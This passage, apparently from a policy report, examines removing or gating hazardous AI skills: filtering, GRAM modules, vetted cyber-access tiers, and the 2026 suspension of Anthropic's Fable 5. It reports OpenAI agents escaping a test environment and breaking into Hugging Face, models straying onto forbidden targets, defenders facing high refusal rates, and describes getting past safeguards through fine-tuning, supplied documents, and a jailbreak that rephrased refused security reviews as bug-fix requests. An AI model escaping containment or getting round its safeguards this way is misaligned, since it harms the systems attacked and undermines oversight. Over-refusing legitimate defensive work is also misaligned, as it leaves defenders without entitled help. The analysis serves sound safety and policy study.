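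The trend is encouraging, but there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also performed unexpectedly well in virology, the field it was supposed to keep, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. Removed fields became harder to restore as models grew, partly because the simulated attacker always had the same amount of text to train on. A real attacker might collect more text for a more useful model.

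Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the most capable models. Roland and colleagues also did not test it after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

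### Restoring the skill with training or documents

An attacker with the weights of a filtered model can try to train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this attack with 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas attackers could generally undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

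In other studies, filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, but the size of the gap varied. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of biology text to restore a model after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering, about seven times as many. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing the strongest form of token filtering took 13 times as much. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so no single multiple applies to filtering in general.

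The need for computing power is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks that each took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running one for longer would add little to the cost. They think good training text may be harder to get. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text would take more expertise to collect. The difficulty of getting such text would hinder an amateur more than a state laboratory that already employs virologists.

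GRAM has been tested against a much weaker attack. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the attacker had about half a million tokens per field, roughly 1.3 per cent of the model's original training text in that field. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could partly restore the skill, as with filtered models.

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well even though they had no stored knowledge of the subject, because they could use the information in the summaries.

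The researchers argue that this adds limited uplift, because a person who can find the document can also read it. That is convincing when the answer is in one paragraph, but less so when a model can read two hundred papers, find two that contradict each other and explain the difference to a beginner. As general reasoning improves, a missing fact may matter less if the model can look it up.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous documents, so it could supplement filtering. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. A hosted service can also use classifiers to inspect the documents users supply and the model's answers.

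A developer could also use this weakness to make exceptions for vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge that the public can't search. A virologist could then use a filtered model for her work, and the developer wouldn't need to train a second model.

### Why cyber skills are harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems less suited to general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. When other researchers filtered out toxic material, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak.

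Much of hazardous virology consists of precise facts, such as how a particular mutation changed a virus. These facts come from laboratory experiments, so a model can't easily work them out by reasoning alone. More capable models might infer some of them from related work, but a biology filter at least has a clear target.

Writing exploits depends more on general ability. Suppose a program crashes whenever someone enters a very long name. To fix the crash, a programmer has to discover that the name has overflowed the memory reserved for it and is overwriting something else. An attacker starts from the same diagnosis, then works out how to overwrite something useful. A model that can read code, trace memory and test its guesses may be able to both fix the crash and exploit it, even if its training data contained nothing about hacking.

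To remove a model's skill at attacking computer systems, a developer might have to filter out so much programming and computer science that the model becomes worse for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security, and whether hazardous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering.

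GRAM's cybersecurity results are inconclusive. The restricted text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, while 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code remained in the general data. Switching off the cyber module made the model worse at predicting those papers. The researchers didn't test whether it could still write an exploit or had become worse at fixing bugs, and a model that small would probably have been poor at both.

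A better experiment would train a much larger model with a cyber module, switch the module off, and measure exploit building and ordinary debugging separately. If only exploit building got worse, a developer could remove cyber skills without making the model much less useful to the public. If debugging got worse too, the restriction would also hurt programmers. If neither changed, the module would have held little of the skill.

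Anthropic has tried to weaken cyber skills in a general-use model. Its April 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. Anthropic still released the model with cyber safeguards, so it was not relying on removal alone.

Biology also has blurred boundaries. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance in chemistry and biology suffered most. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers in general, so switching it off could stop the model from helping a student with virus structure as well as from helping someone make a virus more dangerous. A module limited to the most dangerous work would let the model keep helping the student, but it would have less text to learn from. When Roland and colleagues split the same amount of restricted text among 20 story topics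 instead of four, leaving less for each, removal became somewhat less effective.

These boundary problems in biology hardly matter to a city official preparing to negotiate a waste contract. But a cyber restriction that weakened general reasoning or coding could affect her, for example if she needed the model to write a program to check the contractor's figures.

### Removing skills before an open-weight release

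Removal matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only when users must access the model through systems the developer monitors. But if the developer deletes a module before release, people who download the weights can't switch it on.

A developer could therefore train one model with GRAM, keep the modules for vetted users of its hosted service, and publish the remaining weights. The city official could run the published version on the city's own computers, so no outside company would store her negotiating plans.

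Producing a model that lacks the hazardous skill would normally require a new training run, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to adapt an existing mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Further training puts hazardous knowledge into designated experts, while the original experts are trained on general tasks without the designated ones and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they held. The developer can then remove the designated experts, but the method freezes the parts of the network that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there might remain.

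Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the developer should first attack the stripped model at least as hard as a capable adversary would, by fine-tuning it on the missing material and supplying relevant documents at the same time. This combination defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The developer should then compare the result with what people can already do using other open-weight models. If the stripped model adds no meaningful uplift even after that attack, there is a good case for releasing it. For now, a model without specialised virology is more likely to pass this test than one meant to program very well but be unable to write exploits.

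## Vetting users for the withheld skills

A domain gate without exceptions also blocks the people who defend against attacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Hugging Face's own responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

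Vetted exceptions are meant to solve this problem. To offer them, a developer has to decide what evidence a user must provide for each skill, and what to do about users who pass the check and then misuse the skill.

### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone trying to help a virus escape immunity. Since either could claim to work on vaccines, Wybitul wants the service to rely on evidence from outside the conversation, which is harder to fake. His proposal has four steps:

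1. The developer and experts in the field sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk.
2. They choose a check that users must pass for each category.
3. As the model writes an answer, the service determines whether the answer belongs to one of the categories.
4. The service looks up the user's credentials, then releases the answer or stops it and explains which check the user would have to complete.

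In his biology example, basic knowledge requires no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and material on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. If an answer's classification is uncertain, the service can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

The categories would be narrower than whole subjects. Growing a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, culturing it, purifying it and operating special equipment, and experts would rate each of these by how often people use it for harmless and for harmful purposes. As evidence that this is possible, Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already lists the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

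He argues that exceptions can't make honest users worse off if the developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, because those users can still accept the refusal instead of taking the check. This is right as long as the list of blocked requests stays the same. But a developer with an exceptions process may find it easier to justify blocking more, because it can tell anyone who complains to apply for an exception.

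Wybitul wants to block more in some fields, so that attackers can't get dangerous information by splitting a question into parts that look harmless. If the service withholds those parts by default, an attacker needs a credential to get them, however the questions are worded. But some honest users would lose help they now get. A biology student asking about viral surface proteins is unlikely to have a biosafety certificate, and the BioTIER benchmark lists virus structure among the subjects a model should explain to everyone.

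Vetting would be a small burden for most users. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per person, and Wybitul estimates that even requiring them for all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The share would be far higher for a microbiologist, but she would have to complete the check only once.

The service could classify answers with a separate classifier or with modules inside the model. With modules, the model would need its virology module to answer a virology question, so switching that module on would trigger the credential check. Wybitul had not tested any of this. Current programmes are simpler. They approve a user for a tier, and the tier determines which models the user gets and how much the safeguards block.

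### The tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began offering automated identity checks to individual defenders in February 2026, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme is now called Daybreak. Since August it has had a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that adds offensive testing. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, requires a further approval within Red. The help page that OpenAI maintained in late November describes the following levels:

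| Access | Models | Permitted work | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with standard safeguards | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | No Daybreak application |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Application, plus an identity check and a hardware key for individuals |
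| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber, plus fewer refusals on general models including Astra | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Approved organisations only, with stronger verification |
| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, in addition to the Red models | As for Red | Separate approval and a verified security setup |

Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. Approval alone does not loosen the safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, approved users have to turn on Daybreak before making a request, so their ordinary work stays under the standard rules.

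OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to The Indian Express, GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

An honest tester could cause harm if a model this capable attacked a system she had no permission to test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training therefore included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in a test with forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time, up from 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer model strayed about once in 1,400 times, compared with once in 18 for the older one. OpenAI ran the test itself, and a client's network may contain situations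 that the test did not.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a programme with three tiers, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports. One of the two was Project Glasswing, whose members moved to the top tier. All three tiers include Anthropic's strongest models, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, gave these terms in early December:

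| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
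| Specialized Access | Adds authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Even two days is too long for a hospital under attack, so defenders need to apply before an emergency. Organisations that apply for a higher tier and qualify for a lower one can use the lower tier while they wait.

None of the three tiers permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and all of them leave Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. Approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems must apply separately to do so, and may give those clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

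### How much each tier unlocks

Both companies tested their tiers on offensive tasks. OpenAI used sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten simulated multi-stage operations five times under each set of safeguards.

| Tasks completed | No approval | Defensive tier | Offensive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sensitive requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95% |
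| Anthropic's simulated operations | 0% | 8% | 68% |

The two companies' percentages are not comparable, and OpenAI's last figure is for a different model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. But in both sets of results, the defensive tier unlocks very little offensive skill, while the offensive tier unlocks a great deal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, the safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without any safeguards as 67.6 per cent, so the Red Team safeguards had no measurable effect on these tasks.

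The companies are right to require much stronger evidence for the offensive tiers, because a criminal who gets into one can use nearly all of the model's attacking skill, limited only by monitoring and a short list of prohibited actions. A criminal who gets into the defensive tier with a genuine driving licence still faces most of the blocks.

### Complaints that the defensive tier is too weak

These tests don't show whether the defensive tiers are good enough for defence. Max Justicz, who runs technology at a robotics start-up and looks for software flaws as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe vulnerability affecting the Ubuntu operating system. He gave the model code in which he had found a bug years earlier and asked it for others at least as bad, and it found one after two hours. But he told TechCrunch in November that OpenAI seemed to have "nerfed" Blue recently,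 making it less useful for such work (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). Other security professionals complained that attackers can use open-weight models without guardrails while defenders must use restricted ones.

Justicz's impression is one person's experience, but OpenAI's own rules support part of it. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but face the standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. A vetted defender therefore has to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

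Justicz also said he joined the programme just by uploading a photo of his driving licence. That makes it harder to argue for loosening Blue without also strengthening its checks. A compromise would be to reduce refusals on the newest models for finding and confirming vulnerabilities, while still reserving exploits for Red. This would carry some risk, because a flaw like the one Justicz found is also useful to an attacker.

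### Managed access in biology

Some specialised biological AI tools could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter proposes rating each tool by its risk, setting criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and verifying users more strictly for riskier tools. She drew on interviews with more than 20 experts.

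Wybitul would sort a general model's answers, whereas Carter sorts whole tools. Carter's approach is easier to apply because nobody has to classify millions of answers, and it takes little away from other people. If a developer reserves a virus-design tool for approved laboratories, a city official negotiating a waste contract loses nothing she would have used.

Carter also gives fair access more weight than the cyber programmes do. She wants the platforms that host these tools to set transparent, defensible criteria and apply them consistently. She wants funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. Many biological tools come from developers who might otherwise publish the weights, and free hosting would give them a practical reason not to.

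Vetting for general models is less developed in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced a biology access programme when it launched Claude Fable 5, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives both cyber and biology risks as reasons for limiting that model to vetted organisations. Virologists generally work in laboratories that already have safety officers and official permits, so a biology programme could ask for evidence of these. Cybersecurity has no real equivalent, and many skilled security researchers work alone at home.

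### Why identity does not prove intent

A passport and a live selfie can show that an applicant is who she claims to be. Company records and an email address at the company's domain can link her to an employer. Professional certificates and old test reports can show that she has the skills and has done lawful work before, but none of this evidence shows how she will use the model.

Vetting a user also doesn't prove that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, the staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. But this is a promise about future work, and Anthropic would have to investigate an individual case to find out whether the team had kept it.

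Identity checks are still worth having because they make it easier to hold people responsible. Wybitul expects them to work mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a record for investigators. The checks should discourage a criminal who has to use his own name, but not one who has a convincing false identity or whose government protects him.

In a large programme, even a small risk per user adds up. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 7 per cent for a firm that fills all 75 of its Red Team seats, and about 95 per cent for a programme with 3,000 users. OpenAI says that "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, so it should plan for some of them to abuse their access. Anthropic's seat limits reduce the risk from each organisation,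 but they don't limit how many organisations can join.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the companies' programme pages don't give enough information for a better estimate. Neither page gives an approval rate or says how much abuse the company has detected among approved users. Anthropic gives target times for decisions but not average times, and OpenAI gives no waiting times. A company could publish these numbers without helping attackers, and they would show whether its vetting rejects suspicious applicants or mainly delays honest ones.

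### Stolen accounts and insiders

A criminal who can't pass the vetting may try to take over the account of someone who has. Daybreak's hardware-key requirement makes this much harder. The key is a small device that proves to the login page that its owner is present, and it doesn't work on a fake version of that page. Tricking the owner into typing a password doesn't work either, because the account no longer accepts one.

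Software often logs in with an API key instead, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic lets Defense Access users keep such keys for at most seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them for that tier. It already requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console. OpenAI lets approved organisations use GPT-6 Cyber through its API only from network addresses on an agreed list, so someone who stole a key would also need access to the organisation's network.

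These measures do little to stop a legitimate user from sharing access. Under Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access covers everyone in the organisation, so a small company's bookkeeper would get it along with the security engineer. Red Team Access is stricter. The organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and it has to run background checks and control the devices they use.

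Background checks can find past convictions, but they can't predict whether an employee will later accept a bribe. Anthropic therefore also requires most participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse after approval. Misuse by penetration testers is hard to detect because their normal work looks like a crime. A reviewer would need to know which systems a tester has permission to attack, and that information may not be in the log of her conversations with the model.

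### Small firms and foreign applicants

A penetration tester who works alone can't get an exception as an individual, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. She could register a company and apply to Anthropic through it. A recent credit to the company in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, could count as proof of its work. Without one, the company would have to be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with professional certificates, so a one-person firm wouldn't qualify.

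Foreign applicants face other obstacles. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude a hospital because of what its government might do, even though criminals attack hospitals in every country. A foreign company that tests power grids would also need to pass a review involving the US government. Companies and governments that choose which defenders get the best tools therefore gain some power over the rest.

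Wybitul suggests manual approval for people whose countries don't issue the required certificates. That would help a virologist with an unfamiliar permit, but not an applicant whom the developer distrusts because of where she lives.

Developers can help some of these people without vetting them for direct access. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this approach is much less risky than letting people direct the model themselves. The product suits a company with no security staff, which needs patches more than a model to experiment with. However, it launched only for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, and a detailed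 description of a flaw could also help an attacker who submitted someone else's code.

### Privacy and the dispute over training data

Vetting links a user's legal name to everything she asks the model. For a security researcher, those records can include a client's code and unfixed flaws, so a leak could do more damage than her work prevented. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and ways of reviewing use that reveal as little as possible about individuals.

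In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that from 29 November it would use their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Business customers were exempt. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that the programme had required individuals to adopt the account protection that opts them out. Some researchers objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with them.

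OpenAI then sent a second email promising a way to opt out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop in November that members would still be able to keep their data out of training. He said the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse of its models, not to learn from defenders' work.

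This purpose is much narrower than the one in the first email, which was to improve OpenAI's models, "including" their safeguards. Storing sessions to catch abuse is a reasonable condition for access to hazardous skills. Training a general model on those sessions is harder to justify, because the model might learn about a flaw before anyone has patched it. OpenAI could address this by stating in its terms which models it trains on the data, how long it keeps the data and whether it removes unpatched flaws before training.

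The same email said individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November, though they could still use it through Codex. To keep API access, an independent researcher would have to move to a business account, which would also exempt her from the new data rule.

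## Reserving whole models: what happened in 2026

Vetting can also determine who gets a model at all. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a new model to selected organisations before the public could use it. Anthropic also had to withdraw a model from everyone after the US government barred foreigners from using it.

### Reasons to reserve a whole model

A developer may finish a model before its safeguards are ready. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that a general release of its strongest cyber model needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Releasing the model with weak safeguards would let attackers use it, while keeping it in-house would help no one else. Giving it to a few trusted organisations at least lets them use it to fix their own software.

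The hazard may also be too general to gate by field. Writing exploits, for example, draws heavily on the general coding ability that everyone uses. A model that works for days without supervision can also do serious damage by mistake, with no malicious user for a classifier to catch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore rates autonomy separately from skill. A system moves towards the top tier if it can act for long periods on delegated authority, acquire resources or start other agents, even if its test scores alone would put it in the middle tier.

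Defenders may need a head start, because an attacker who gets the same model on the same day needs to find only one unpatched flaw. Anthropic argued in April that securing the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). By June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

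A small group is also easier to monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 5,000 harmless sessions produce 20 false alarms, whereas a public service would have thousands. One person can investigate 20 alarms properly, and the developer knows whom to call about each one.

The head start and the easier monitoring are good reasons to choose the first users of cyber skills carefully, but they don't justify refusing a city official help with a waste contract. Reserving the whole model makes sense only if the developer can't yet separate the dangerous skills from the rest, or if the general abilities are dangerous too.

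### What the public would get under the three-tier proposal

*MAIAM* would make such restrictions permanent for the most capable systems. It rates a system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the fields where it works, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A general model rated 3 for capability and 1 for everything else would therefore be in Tier 3, and only vetted organisations could use it. A developer couldn't avoid this by offering the model for education, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier required by a system's capability.

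The public would get Tier 1, small or simplified models that anyone could download. According to the proposal, these models provide most of the educational value of larger ones with much less potential for misuse. That is plausible for someone learning how AI works, but the city official needs to find the clause that will cost money in year six, and a weaker model may miss it.

She could register for a Tier 2 model, since that tier is meant for businesses and developers as well as researchers, but it would still be less capable than the best models. If the waste contractor belonged to a group that also ran power stations, the group might qualify for Tier 3 as an operator of critical infrastructure. Registering for Tier 2 then wouldn't give the official a model as capable as the group's.

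The proposal concedes that restricting the best models concentrates capability in fewer hands. It says a broad Tier 2, with Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors, would manage this problem without removing it. It also calls for independent evaluators to define the tiers, so that companies don't decide who gets what. Independent evaluators would probably choose more fairly, but the official would still be using a weaker model.

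A model's tier would depend largely on whether the evaluators tested it with its classifiers on or off. With the classifiers off, Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, so both would belong in Tier 3. With them on, Fable 5 might qualify for Tier 2 because the classifiers block most of its hazardous skills. Testing with the classifiers on would bring the proposal much closer to domain gating.

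### How long the public waited

None of the restrictions on general use in 2026 lasted as long as the ones *MAIAM* proposes.

| Model | Who could use it | Period | Wait for the public | What the company still offered everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | From 7 April | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Claude Opus models |
| Claude Fable 5 | No customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 |
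| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected partners, testers and governments | From 30 September | About two weeks, for paying users | Older Gemini models |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but eventually wanted to release models of the same class with new safeguards.

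On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software would cause the most harm if attacked. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The early results support the argument for a head start. The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. Mythos Preview also found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But these are Anthropic's own figures. Attackers can also still use a flaw until someone fixes it, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the model found.

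The programme was also small compared with the need. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, a programme with 200 members reached one in a thousand of them. A small hospital might benefit when a large supplier patches its software, but it couldn't use the model to check its own systems.

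Reserving Mythos Preview kept a better general model from people with no interest in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed the model's cyber skills to its strong coding and reasoning, which would also help someone analyse a contract. A city official who had to sign a contract in May would have used an Opus model to analyse it instead.

Even if her contractor belonged to a Glasswing partner, it wouldn't necessarily have had better advice, because Nolan reports that partners received the model for defensive security work. Partners that kept to that purpose gained little advisory power, but they left the model's general abilities largely unused. Any that also used it to prepare for negotiations had up to 63 days of help that nobody outside the scheme could get.

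Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, sooner than its statements had suggested. A week earlier, it had written that the necessary safeguards didn't exist and described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. It launched the model with a wide safety margin, so it had probably stopped waiting for precision.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. The public's wait therefore also depended partly on staffing. The company might have been able to offer general help earlier if it had assigned more people and accepted a cruder gate that refused more legitimate requests.

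### How the June directive closed Fable 5 to everyone

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

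The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get past the safeguards against malicious use, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported.

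There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a report. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos 5's full ability to build exploits, any user who learned of it could quickly have become much more dangerous. The government could restore access later but couldn't undo an attack on a hospital. This argument depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked, which the security experts disputed.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports her account of the experiment. The researchers gave several Claude models code with known flaws, and new code with planted flaws, and asked them to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts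 that test whether the patches work.

Moussouris argued that the second request worked because it was defensive. In her view, Anthropic couldn't remove the ability to answer it without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. When Anthropic blocked the technique, false flags on coding requests increased, which fits her argument.

On 14 June, security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures. The signatories called the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said people could get similar help from GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they also warned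 the suspension would take good tools from defenders while China's models were only months behind.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who led the letter, later reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks that other public models didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Many signatories use such models in their work, so they have an interest in keeping access. But Anthropic's tests of weaker models also suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker very little extra help. On the evidence made public, the experts were right that the jailbreak didn't justify the directive.

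If the Mythos models were as ordinary as the letter claimed, the case for reserving them would also be weaker. Anthropic disputed that they were ordinary, saying Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The two accounts of the jailbreak could both be right, since it unlocked only a small part of what the model could do.

### What turned a cyber problem into a shutdown

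The reported problem concerned one narrow set of cyber requests. A domain gate could have dealt with it by sending more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until Anthropic had a better classifier. The official could have kept using Fable 5 for her contract, and the biology student for statistics. Because officials doubted the cyber safeguards and the directive covered the whole model, users also lost help unrelated to cybersecurity.

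The order barred foreigners, but without identity checks Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so Americans lost the model as well. In principle, a domain gate lets a developer serve people without knowing who they are, but that becomes a weakness if someone imposes a rule about identity.

Checking everyone's nationality would have kept Fable 5 open to Americans, including criminals, while a foreign city that relied on it for advice would still have lost access. Nationality is a poor guide to intent. The checks would have barred a French nurse living in Boston and a foreign engineer who worked on the safeguards at Anthropic.

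Better checks might even make such bans last longer. Because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, the June directive immediately affected American companies, whose security leaders protested within two days. A ban that affected only foreigners would probably have met less opposition in the United States. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed controls on their users' nationality. If developers build those controls, a service that was open to anyone could start requiring a passport.

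The models also returned in an unexpected order, because officials were willing to trust a list of known users before they trusted Fable 5's classifiers. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which has the same weights and many more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July.

This shows that identity gating is easier for officials to assess, an advantage that has little to do with how well it prevents harm. An official can read a list of 100 organisations in a few minutes, but to judge a classifier she has to understand what it blocks, how often it fails and what an attacker gains when it does. A developer that relies on domain gating therefore needs to give outsiders enough evidence to assess the gate before a problem arises. After the June case, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to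 its safeguards as well as its models.

After the 30 June settlement, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A foreign water company could use the public model from 1 July but might still have been waiting for the cyber capabilities it had been promised.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a safeguarded model with a guest list

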